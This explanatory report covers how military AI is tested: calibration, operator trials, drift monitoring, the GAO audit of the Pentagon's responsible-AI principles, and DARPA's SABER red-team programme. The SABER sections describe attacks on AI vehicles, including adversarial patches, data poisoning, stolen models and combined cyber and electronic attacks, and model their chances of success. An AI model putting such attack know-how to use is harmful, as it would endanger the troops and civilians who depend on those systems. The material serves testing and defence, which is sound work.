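The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the scores are off by ten percentage points on average. If every detection in the Air Force trial fell into a single bin, Simpson's rounded figures would give an ECE of 0.65.

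A low ECE can hide serious errors. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of desert and snow detections, and is right 95% of the time in the desert and 65% in snow. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero even though the score is off by 15 percentage points in each condition. Testers therefore need to calculate ECE separately for each condition. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. In the base-rate example, software that gave every vehicle a 0.001 chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish targets from other vehicles.

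Calibration matters because people use the scores to filter alarms. If a display hides detections below 0.8 and the scores are well calibrated, the commander knows roughly what error rate to expect among the rest. In conditions like those of the Air Force trial, the filter would probably have removed few of the wrong detections. The trial also suggests that operators can't rely on low confidence to show that a model has left its operating envelope. Developers can rescale the scores using labelled images from the new conditions, but the problem often arises because they lack such images.

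### Testing the software with soldiers

The comparison of 84% for soldiers with 60% for Maven rates them separately, but in use they work together, and the result depends heavily on how. The following estimates assume that both figures are detection rates for the same set of images, and that soldiers and software miss targets independently of each other. If soldiers search every image and the software adds whatever it finds, together they miss only 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of targets and find about 94%. If the soldiers look only at what the software has flagged, they cannot find more than 60%. If they also recognise only 84% of the real targets among the flagged objects, the total falls to about 50%.

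Target-recognition software can be useful even if it is less accurate than people, when there are too many images for people to check. Algorithms can outdo people at finding objects at scale, though not necessarily in accuracy, according to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point. If targets are spread evenly and soldiers have time for only one image in a hundred, they will find less than 1% of the targets by themselves. With software that scans every image, they might find half. A fair test therefore gives soldiers a realistic number of images and a realistic deadline, and compares their results with and without the software.

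The CDAO guidance calls for testing with representative service members instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, and for measuring workload under both normal and abnormal conditions. Testers should also check whether people rely on the software more where it performs well and less where it performs badly. In the Fort Liberty exercise, soldiers confirmed one decommissioned tank, which is little evidence of how carefully they would check the software's hundredth proposal of a night shift.

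One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be automation bias, which investigators also suspected in the Patriot crews, or the detections could have been good enough to approve quickly. Testers can find out by mixing known false alarms into the queue.

The invented base-rate example shows how much precision depends on this check. Suppose analysts review all 1,094 alarms, approve 90% of the real targets and wrongly approve 5% of the false alarms. They pass on about 86 real targets and 50 false alarms, which raises precision from under 9% to 63%. If haste leads them to approve 20% of the false alarms, they pass on about 200 of them and precision drops to 30%. The pressure to hurry has probably increased, since GZERO Media (2026) reports that adding language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets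 a day.

### What the tests miss

A team can follow all of these steps and still miss a factor that nobody listed. If every tank in the images stands at the end of fresh tracks in sand, the model may learn to detect the tracks. It will then pass a test on separate images from the same desert, because the tracks are there too, but fail when the tank drives on asphalt.

Metamorphic testing can catch some of these shortcuts. Testers change something that should not affect the answer, such as the brightness of the image or the ground behind the tank, and check whether the label stays the same. They don't need new labels, but someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it. Simulation allows far more variations than a test range, but the Department of Defense cautions that current simulations are not ready for mission-realistic testing of AI, partly because a model may depend on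 details that the simulation's designers left out.

Deliberate deception is another gap in reliability testing, and DARPA has a dedicated programme for studying it. Recognition tests also can't establish whether an attack is lawful. For example, correctly identifying a tank counts as a success even if its crew has surrendered and attacking them would be unlawful.

Writing four months after the guidebook appeared, Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms, and that this endangers both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war. The guidebook largely supports her on prediction. It describes good ways to measure what a model does under tested conditions, but acknowledges that no underlying theory exists for extending the results to untested ones. Testers can reduce that uncertainty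 by sampling more densely, which costs money, or by approving the software for a narrower range of conditions, which makes it less useful.

### Monitoring and retraining

Because testing before fielding leaves gaps, the CDAO guidance suggests releasing the software in stages, for example to selected users first, and agreeing in advance on the level of performance at which somebody must step in. Performance can drift even if the software stays the same, for example because the season changes, a lens gets dirty, or the unit moves to another country.

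Testers can detect drift by comparing the statistical properties of recent images with those of the training images. This requires no labels and would probably detect a change such as the first snowfall. But a change in the images does not prove that errors have increased, and the system has to record its inputs, which may require equipment that missions don't otherwise need.

To measure errors, someone must check a sample of results. False alarms are easy to find this way. In the base-rate example, an analyst who checked 100 alarms chosen at random would expect about 91 to be false. Missed targets are much harder to find because there are only five among the 98,906 vehicles without an alarm, or about one in 20,000. A unit that wants to know how many targets its software misses needs another source, such as reports from troops on the ground or test vehicles parked in known places.

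If monitoring shows that the model does badly in snow, developers can add snowy images and retrain it. Retraining can alter any of the model's internal numbers, so its answers for desert images may also change. Suppose testers run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images. The new version corrects 150 old errors and makes 50 new ones, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. If 40 of the new errors are desert buses labelled as armoured vehicles, a commander in the desert was better off with the old version.

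The team therefore has to repeat the tests for every condition in the envelope and recheck calibration. It also has to search for worst cases again, because the old weak spots may have disappeared and new ones may have appeared. The team needs new snowy test images to replace any that developers used for retraining. It also has to repeat some trials with operators, because people who have learned where the old version goes wrong may trust the new one in the wrong places.

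The team can reuse the rest of its work, including its list of conditions, its experimental design, its recording equipment and any test images that developers have never seen. Computers can rerun the image tests cheaply, but exercises with soldiers and vehicles remain slow and expensive. The Department of Defense concludes that programmes will have to keep paying for test teams and facilities that they would normally reduce or close once a system is in service.

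## The 2026 audit of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Measurements of accuracy and calibration mostly concern the "reliable" principle. None of the principles sets a numerical threshold, so somebody has to supply one before testers can do much with them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the department was putting the principles and its later guidance into practice. GAO surveyed officials about 10 projects but did not test any systems.

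### From principles to questions

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense added six tenets in May 2021 on how the department should organise its work. They cover governance, the trust of troops, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with allies and other outsiders, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", and assigned them to offices. For testing, the tenets mean that officials should write responsible AI into a system's formal requirements and that testers should include real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said that the 2021 document is a memo and not a department instruction, but that the department had signalled that officials should implement it.

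CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, also offers project teams a Responsible AI Toolkit. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out the toolkit's questions for the evaluation stage. A team has to say whether it tested the sensor, the data and the model, separately and together, and whether it tested how the devices in a swarm work together. It also has to say whether it tested for natural and deliberate disturbances, drift, poisoned data, human error and malicious use.

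The questions have no pass marks, so a team could answer yes to most of them after one poor test. None is specifically about bias or switching a system off. But the team must confirm that how it turns concepts into measurements makes sense for the intended use and the ethical principles. The following examples do this for the drone that marks military vehicles, using invented numbers.

### A test for "equitable"

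Under this principle, the department promises deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, according to IBM's Japanese-language vendor guide, *防衛分野における「責任あるAI」原則の実装*. The word "unintended" matters because some bias is deliberate, as when a drone is designed to mark tanks and ignore buses. The bias would be unintended if the drone mistook some civilians' vehicles for military ones more often than others'. For example, farmers in the area might drive pickup trucks, which armed groups also use, while townspeople drive small cars. If the developers had few pictures of farm pickups, the farmers may face more false alarms.

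IBM advises its clients to measure fairness and write it into their requirements. The drone could be required to mark no more than 3% of either group's vehicles as military, with the farmers' rate no more than 2 percentage points above the townspeople's. Without the 3% limit, developers could close the gap by making the drone worse at recognising small cars.

Testers fly the drone past n independent vehicles of each kind and count the false alarms. If f₁ is the measured rate for pickups and f₂ the rate for cars, the 95% upper bound on the gap is approximately

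f₁ − f₂ + 1.645 × √(f₁(1 − f₁)/n + f₂(1 − f₂)/n).

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because only a gap that is too large counts against the drone. The drone passes if the bound is below 2 points. With 1,000 vehicles of each kind, 20 false alarms for pickups and 10 for cars give a measured gap of 1 point and a bound of about 1.9, so it passes. With 300 of each and the same rates, the bound is about 2.6 and the drone fails, because the testers have too little evidence to clear it. If they judged the measured gap alone, a biased drone could more easily pass a short test by luck.

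Tests can measure different rates, but someone also has to make the ethical choice of which one should be equal across districts. Suppose the drone has the detection and false-alarm rates of the earlier base-rate example, 95% and 1%, in every district, so there is no gap by the measure above. About 9% of its alarms would still be false in a district where one vehicle in ten is military, and about 91% where one in a thousand is. Residents of the second district could reasonably call that unfair. To equalise the share of alarms that are false, developers would have to accept different error rates in the two districts.

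### A test for "governable"

A governable system, in the 2020 definition, does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and allows people to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves. For an armed version of the drone, this could mean that the operator can stop a wrong attack before impact in at least 99% of cases. Let t₁ be the time the operator takes to notice the error, t₂ the time to decide and send the command, and t₃ the time the drone takes to break off. A stop is successful if

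t₁ + t₂ + t₃ < T,

where T is the time left before impact when the error begins.

A bench test of the stop button measures only t₃. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice an error but has only 15 will stop the drone too late, even if it breaks off within half a second of the command. Testers should work on a range, with an inert warhead and ordinary operators under a normal workload, and send the drone towards a wrong target at moments the operators can't predict. By the rule of three, the pass mark is 300 independent trials without a late stop. Testers also need to limit needless stops, for example to 5% of correct attacks, because otherwise an operator who aborted every attack would pass.

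Jamming makes the requirement harder to write. If the enemy cuts the radio link, the operator's command never arrives, so the designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do. If it breaks off, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it. Testers can check whether the drone follows the rule the designers chose, but 300 clean trials with a working link don't test how it behaves without one.

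### What a test cannot settle

Testers can also check traceability. They could pick 59 of the drone's alarms at random and ask an outsider to work out which version of the model produced each one, and from what training data. If the outsider succeeds every time, the testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of alarms are traceable, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. The "responsible" principle is harder to check because it requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care. An auditor can confirm that a named person holds the job. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), for example, comes from officials in such posts. It is much harder to establish whether a person in such a post judges well.

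The toolkit's evaluation questions do not cover lawfulness or proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Testing can improve the estimates in this comparison, for example by measuring how often software that counts people near a target misses some of them. But civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage also depends on the situation, since destroying a supply truck may matter a great deal the night before an offensive and very little a week later. An attack by the same drone with the same test scores could therefore be lawful before the offensive and unlawful a week later.

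Pass marks raise a similar problem. Testers can establish that the drone wrongly marks fewer than 3% of farmers' trucks, but not that 3% is acceptable, because that depends on what happens next. The rate may be tolerable if an analyst then spends a minute checking the picture, but indefensible if the drone attacks.

Test results still help people make these judgements. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that people need a robust understanding of a military AI system's operating boundaries to exercise judgement over it, and that they gain this understanding through development, testing and training.

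### What GAO found

A Senate committee asked for the audit in its report on the 2025 defence bill. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO ran its survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025. It went to 10 parts of the Pentagon, and each answered about one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes the audit at length, lists the 10 parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

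| Subject of the question | Answers for the 10 projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements and the tenets | 4 said the two were not aligned |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

The six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the worst, because testing is meant to find risks. The four that reported none may be safe, at an early stage, or not tested enough.

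The answers on requirements are more worrying, because testers normally check a system against its requirements. If the requirements leave out a tenet, a contractor can deliver what the Pentagon ordered and pass every test without following that tenet. KJZZ reports that four projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, whereas EconoTimes reports that none of those projects' requirements matched them, which would be worse.

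Without monitoring, the owners of a fielded system may not notice drift. Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may mean that the team had not planned that far ahead. The published totals don't show how many projects gave both troubling answers, so the number with misaligned requirements, uncertain monitoring or both could be anywhere from four to seven of the 10.

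Some respondents also described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny, and the Air Force complained that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Without that information, the outsider in the traceability test could not finish the task.

GAO also looked at the central offices that should help such teams. CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete. The Pentagon had authorised 10 posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. The working council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative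 AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during that gap.

### What a survey of 10 projects can show

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher. The 10 projects are less than 3% of that total. GAO cautioned that its results do not generalise to the rest.

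The audit's 10 projects were not a random sample, so its results could be far from the true rates across the department's 378 projects, in either direction. Even a random sample of 10 would have given only rough estimates. If four of the 10 had misaligned requirements, the 95% confidence interval for the department would run from about 12% to 74%, or from 46 to 279 projects. If all 10 had followed the tenets, up to about 26% of the department's projects could still have failed to follow them, since a random sample would miss all of those projects about 5% of the time (0.74^10).

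The survey refutes the claim that every Pentagon AI project has requirements in line with the tenets, since a single exception is enough to do so. It also shows gaps in major parts of the armed forces, and the obstacles that officials described are useful to whoever has to fix the gaps.

The survey cannot show whether any of the 10 systems is biased or hard to stop. The officials described their own projects, so some may have been too generous and others may not have known what colleagues had planned. They also answered before the January 2026 AI strategy, which put more weight on speed, so the survey cannot measure that strategy's effect.

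The figures on posts and lines of effort do not have the sampling problem, since they cover the whole division and the whole plan. But they only measure activity. A completed line of effort may have changed nothing in the field, and readers cannot tell from the number 29 how many of the unfinished ones concern testing.

### The Pentagon's response and the argument about speed

GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring of the office, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's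 agreement to address staffing.

GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations. In a 2023 report, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed only in part with that report's recommendations.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that staffing and committee cycles of months and years were unacceptable. He said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". For example, if an opponent fields a better drone first, friendly troops may die while a committee is still reviewing their own drone for fairness.

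The Pentagon's 2022 plan made the opposite case, that responsible AI builds trust and that troops adopt a system sooner when they trust it. GAO accepts this reasoning and, according to ExecutiveGov, warned that the missing charter and empty posts could slow the fielding of AI. Daniels told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Project Maven offer some support for this reasoning, but their decision shows the harm of fielding poor software early rather than the benefit of ethical requirements in particular.

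Neither side has offered figures on how long comparable projects took with and without such requirements. The burden probably varies by principle. Testers who already count false alarms can measure bias with little extra work by recording the type of each civilian vehicle, if they have enough pictures of each type. The 300 trials of stopping the drone need range time and operators, but a commander would want many of them anyway, because a drone that nobody can stop may also hit friendly troops. Hegseth's complaint applies more clearly to committees than to tests like these, though four components complained in the audit about a committee that had stopped meeting.

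An ethical requirement can sometimes delay a system that otherwise works. Suppose the drone recognises small cars well but marks 8% of farm pickups as military. Under the 3% limit, the whole project waits while developers collect more pictures, even if a unit needs the drone now. The commander could instead field it in the towns and keep it away from farmland until developers retrain it, as long as the unit can enforce that restriction.

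## DARPA's red team for battlefield AI

DARPA is paying specialists to attack AI-enabled vehicles in field exercises and measure the effect, whereas GAO relied on what officials told it about their own projects. DARPA announced the programme, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in January 2025. Over 24 months, it wants to build a model red team whose tools and procedures other parts of the Pentagon can adopt. The targets are self-driving ground vehicles and rotary-wing drones that the armed forces could field within one to three years.

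Researchers have fooled many AI models, but SABER's first public notice, DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), argued that nobody had demonstrated such attacks practically in operational settings, so the risk to battlefield systems was unknown. Without that evidence, an army may take the laboratory results at face value and reject useful vehicles, or dismiss the results and buy vehicles that an enemy can stop cheaply.

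### From a stop sign to GARD

By 2014, researchers had shown that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its answers. Early attacks altered image files directly, but an enemy can rarely alter the images inside a drone's system. Researchers later altered the scene in front of the camera instead. A common method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern attached to an object or placed in the camera's view.

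In the best-known physical experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier did so in 100% of the images taken in a laboratory setting and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The experiment tested how the classifier labelled images, not whether a self-driving car would fail to stop.

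DARPA (2019) used an altered stop sign of this kind to explain why it was starting an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It wrote that in a real attack the car would accelerate through the sign, but a wrong label does not prove that the car would do so. GARD aimed to defend models against attack. Existing defences protected models against specific attacks their designers knew in advance, while attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model, according to DARPA's *GARD*.

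GARD also tried to improve how researchers test defences. DARPA (2021) said that the programme's Armory testbed let them run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test. Executive Gov (2021) reported that GARD used a public set of images showing real adversarial patches, partly to stop researchers making common mistakes when they evaluated their own defences. The Pentagon planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024. DARPA official Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the agency had by then passed some of the tools to CDAO.

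SABER does not continue this work on defences. Its red team will share its findings with the vehicles' owners, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme.

### What changes outside the laboratory

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited companies to bid, describes steps in an attack that laboratory researchers usually skip. On a battlefield, the attacker must first obtain information about the model and then find a way to deliver the attack. The attack must also work on video from a moving camera instead of a single image, and survive the sensor's processing. DARPA concludes that laboratory results give a high upper bound on how well attacks work, and that nobody knows how close real attacks would come to it.

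Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, describes a military exercise in South Australia in late 2023 in which Australian scientists simulated electronic, electro-optical and navigation attacks on robotic ground vehicles from Britain and the United States. A Pentagon official called the work "rigorous red teaming". The published account contains no results and doesn't make clear whether any attack targeted an AI model rather than a radio or a satellite-navigation receiver. The exercise therefore doesn't fill the gap that DARPA identified, but it weakens the claim that no such testing existed.

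DARPA's wording varied. Its January 2025 notice called the risks unknown, whereas the programme's web page, *SABER*, calls them "largely unknown" and refers to a limited ability to assess deployed systems. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, stated more bluntly in his slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), that operational AI red-teaming does not exist.

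### Four kinds of technique

The red team can draw on four kinds of technique, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE.

| Technique | What the red team acts on | Possible effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Objects and surfaces in view of the sensors | The model misses or mislabels something |
| Adversarial AI | Weak points in how the model turns inputs into answers | An input that looks harmless causes an error |
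| Cyber | Computers, databases and data links | The team copies the model or corrupts it |
| Electronic warfare | Signals that reach the sensors | The model receives degraded or false data |

A single attack may need several of them. For the painted tank, the team would use adversarial AI to work out which pattern fools the model and physical techniques to produce paint that keeps its colours in bright sun. DARPA calls the full sequence of steps an AI kill chain.

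Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. His slides mark eight points of attack along the path from sensor to decision. At the start, an enemy could arrange a scene so that the drone's owners collect misleading training pictures. Further along, the enemy could corrupt the stored data, tamper with the model or interfere with the camera feed. The exercises include a working system for retraining the model, so the red team can try poisoning as well as evasion. The vehicle's owners may not train on the poisoned data, which makes the test more realistic.

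SABER counts an attack only if it works through an AI component. Using a cyber attack to steal a model's weights is in scope, and so is changing those weights to make a vehicle steer wrongly. Taking over the steering directly is out of scope, because the Pentagon already has a process for cybersecurity tests and DARPA wants to isolate the risk that AI adds. SABER therefore cannot measure the total risk to a vehicle, since an enemy might take over the steering without attacking the AI.

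SABER excludes language models and other generative AI, but not enemy systems. DARPA told a bidder in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope". A method that exposes a weakness in an American drone might also help American troops defeat a foreign one, which gives DARPA a further reason to keep successful methods secret.

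### From a model error to a failed mission

A wrong label on one frame may not affect a mission at all. Suppose a self-driving car takes ten frames of the altered stop sign and brakes if it reads any of them correctly. If the stickers fooled the classifier in 84.8% of frames and each frame were independent, all ten would be wrong only

0.848^10 = 19%

of the time, and the car would stop on the other 81% of approaches. But neighbouring frames are seldom independent. If the classifier got either all ten right or all ten wrong, the car would fail to stop about 85% of the time. The frame-by-frame result is compatible with both figures.

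For the painted tank, an attack has to pass through several stages. All the numbers in this example are invented. The pattern is visible to the drone on 50% of passes, because mud, trees or the viewing angle hide it on the rest. It fools the model in 80% of frames, which for simplicity will also stand for the chance that it fools the model on a given pass. The drone's tracking software links detections from successive frames and can fill short gaps, so the error survives tracking only 40% of the time. If the stages are independent, the drone misses the tank because of the pattern on

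0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%, of passes.

A laboratory could truthfully report a success rate of 80% for a pattern that works on fewer than one pass in five. Independence means that success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Without it, the calculation needs conditional probabilities. Let V stand for "the pattern is visible", F for "it fools the model" and S for "the error survives tracking". The combined chance is then

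P(V) × P(F given V) × P(S given V and F).

Weather alone can make the stages depend on each other. Suppose half of all passes take place in clear air and half in haze, and the stages are independent within each half.

| | Visible | Fools the model | Survives tracking | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Haze | 10% | 65% | 10% | 0.7% |
| All passes | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

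The averages for the three stages are the same as before, but the combined effect has risen from 16% to 30% because the stages tend to succeed together. A crew that can wait for clear air gets 60%. Dependence between stages can also help the drone. If the pattern only works at close range, the tracker may ignore the error because it has already followed the tank for a minute. The three averages alone allow any combined effect from 0% to 40%.

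An opponent who combines techniques goes further and changes the stage probabilities themselves. Suppose the enemy has copied the drone's software and can try out patterns against both the model and the tracker. This raises the chance of fooling the model to 95% and of surviving tracking to 80%. Electronic interference also pushes the drone onto routes from which the pattern is visible on 90% of passes. The combined effect is now

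0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 68%.

The testers' 16% was correct for a pattern used alone, but multiplying those figures can't predict the result of a combined attack. DARPA's remark about an upper bound doesn't apply to a combined attack either. The laboratory never tested a pattern that the enemy had improved with a copy of the software, so its 80% was not an upper bound on the combined attack's effect on the model.

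Each technique added to an attack is also another step that can fail. If the enemy manages to set up the combined attack only a quarter of the time and otherwise uses the original pattern, the average effect is 0.25 × 68% + 0.75 × 16% = 29%. An exercise therefore has to make the red team attempt the early steps rather than assume they succeeded. Bastian claims in the slides that no previous work had combined physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic attacks in this way.

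### Who attacks and who supplies the vehicles

The red team consists of contractors and a government team, which may include national laboratories and research centres. The contractors develop or select the techniques, and one contractor combines them into a common toolkit. The government team works out the attack procedures and carries out the attacks. Other research groups act as the blue team and supply vehicles they have already developed.

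The government team also designs the exercises and evaluates the results. This puts people with detailed knowledge in charge of measurement, but it also lets them grade attacks they helped to plan. An outside evaluator would make a favourable result more convincing. DARPA does keep the red and blue sides from interacting during the tests.

SABER has four stages. The first four months are for preparation, the next nine for an exercise with ground vehicles, and another nine for an exercise with drones. In the last two months, the teams write up their procedures and finish the toolkit.

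| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Camera and thermal |
| Mission | Drive across terrain to a goal | Reconnaissance or strike |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

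Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The later experiments include the contractors' new techniques.

The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or the model's internal numbers. DARPA also plans to compare four levels of access: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. This comparison could be one of the most useful results. If an attack stops a vehicle under white-box conditions but fails under black-box conditions, the owners' priority is to keep the software out of enemy hands. If the attack works at every level, secrecy will not protect the vehicle.

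The exercises will also vary how easy the attacks are to notice. A person supervises the vehicles and may notice a large, odd-looking pattern that fools the camera, unless automation bias leads them to trust the system instead.

Bastian argues in his slides that procedures that work in both exercises should carry over to other battlefield systems, because the ground vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement. An attack that succeeds in both would support this claim, although two systems are a small sample. If an attack succeeds on the ground vehicle but fails on the drone, the testers will need to use design of experiments, as DARPA plans, to find which difference was responsible.

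### What SABER measures

DARPA scores the red team with a formula called the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack slows it to 16 km/h, P is 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ show how much each of the three matters in a given setting and add up to 1. A harmful, fast and cheap attack makes the denominator small and the score high.

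DARPA expects the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P counts for half and T and C for a quarter each. At the baseline, P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.4, so

ARTE = 1 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 1.54.

The red team can reach the 40% target by doing more damage. If time and cost stay the same, it has to cut P from 0.8 to about 0.43, which means the vehicle averages less than half its normal speed. It can also reach the target by reducing T to 0.15 and C to 0.10 while P stays at 0.8. The score then becomes 2.16, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

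Both changes matter to a commander, because an enemy is more likely to use a quick, cheap attack. But they call for different responses, and the combined score does not distinguish them. DARPA says it wants the metric to show trade-offs between several workable attacks, which would require reporting P, T and C separately. Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for operational security risk. That inverse gets smaller as attacks improve, so it would make more sense as a measure of safety.

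Average speed is an incomplete measure of harm for the ground vehicle. An attack that sends it to the wrong place at full speed, or makes it overlook a person, might barely lower the average. Mission success is a better measure for the drones, but a week limits the number of flights. If a drone completes 45 of 50 missions without an attack and 36 of 50 with one, its success rate falls by 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. The attack probably works, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

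SABER's design also makes it hard to tell whether the new tools caused any improvement. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with these tools can assess vehicles better than a team without them. The only planned measurement without the new tools is the baseline, which comes first. The attackers also get to know the vehicle over the following eight months, so they would probably improve somewhat even with their old tools. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the two effects but cost more.

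The score measures how much the red team improves, so a high score doesn't establish that the vehicle is unfit for use, or a low one that it is safe. DARPA has published no level of P at which a vehicle would fail, and somebody else will have to decide how much degradation a unit can accept.

### Contracts and results up to late 2026

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025 but awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems received $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. These awards total about $12.6 million. The announcements do not identify which company will integrate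 the toolkit.

If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and its first two experiments would have taken place in June and August. If they began in May, the baseline experiment would have taken place in September. DARPA has not announced the exercise dates, so these are inferences from the contracts.

By late October 2026, no exercise report or result was public. This is weak evidence about how the programme is going, because SABER is classified up to SECRET, participants need a security clearance to attend the exercises, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. Outsiders may never learn which attacks worked. DARPA could still release figures such as the range of P at each level of access without describing the methods, and these would be enough to show how far laboratory results overstate the danger.

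The toolkit's intended government users include DOT&E and US Cyber Command. They will also need a test range where a red team can combine physical, cyber and digital attacks, and guidelines for certifying the teams. Bastian's slides list the lack of both among other gaps.

The ground vehicles for the first exercise probably come from RACER, another DARPA programme, which develops self-driving off-road vehicles. A bidder named RACER in a question about the sensors, and DARPA answered without correcting the bidder. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a mid-October exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemy forces. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human had to approve any shot. This requirement could prevent an attack on a wrongly labelled object, but it cannot help when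 the sensors miss a target.

Bastian told SIGNAL Media that ground vehicles need thorough red-teaming before the Army deploys them widely. The testers at Fort Knox already considered the vehicles ready to deploy for tasks such as carrying food and ammunition. However, no public results show how the vehicles perform when someone attacks their AI.

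## Red-teaming language models on military networks

SABER excludes language models, although far more military staff work with them than with self-driving vehicles. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025) stated at the launch that every tool on the site was certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised AI on 3 million desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

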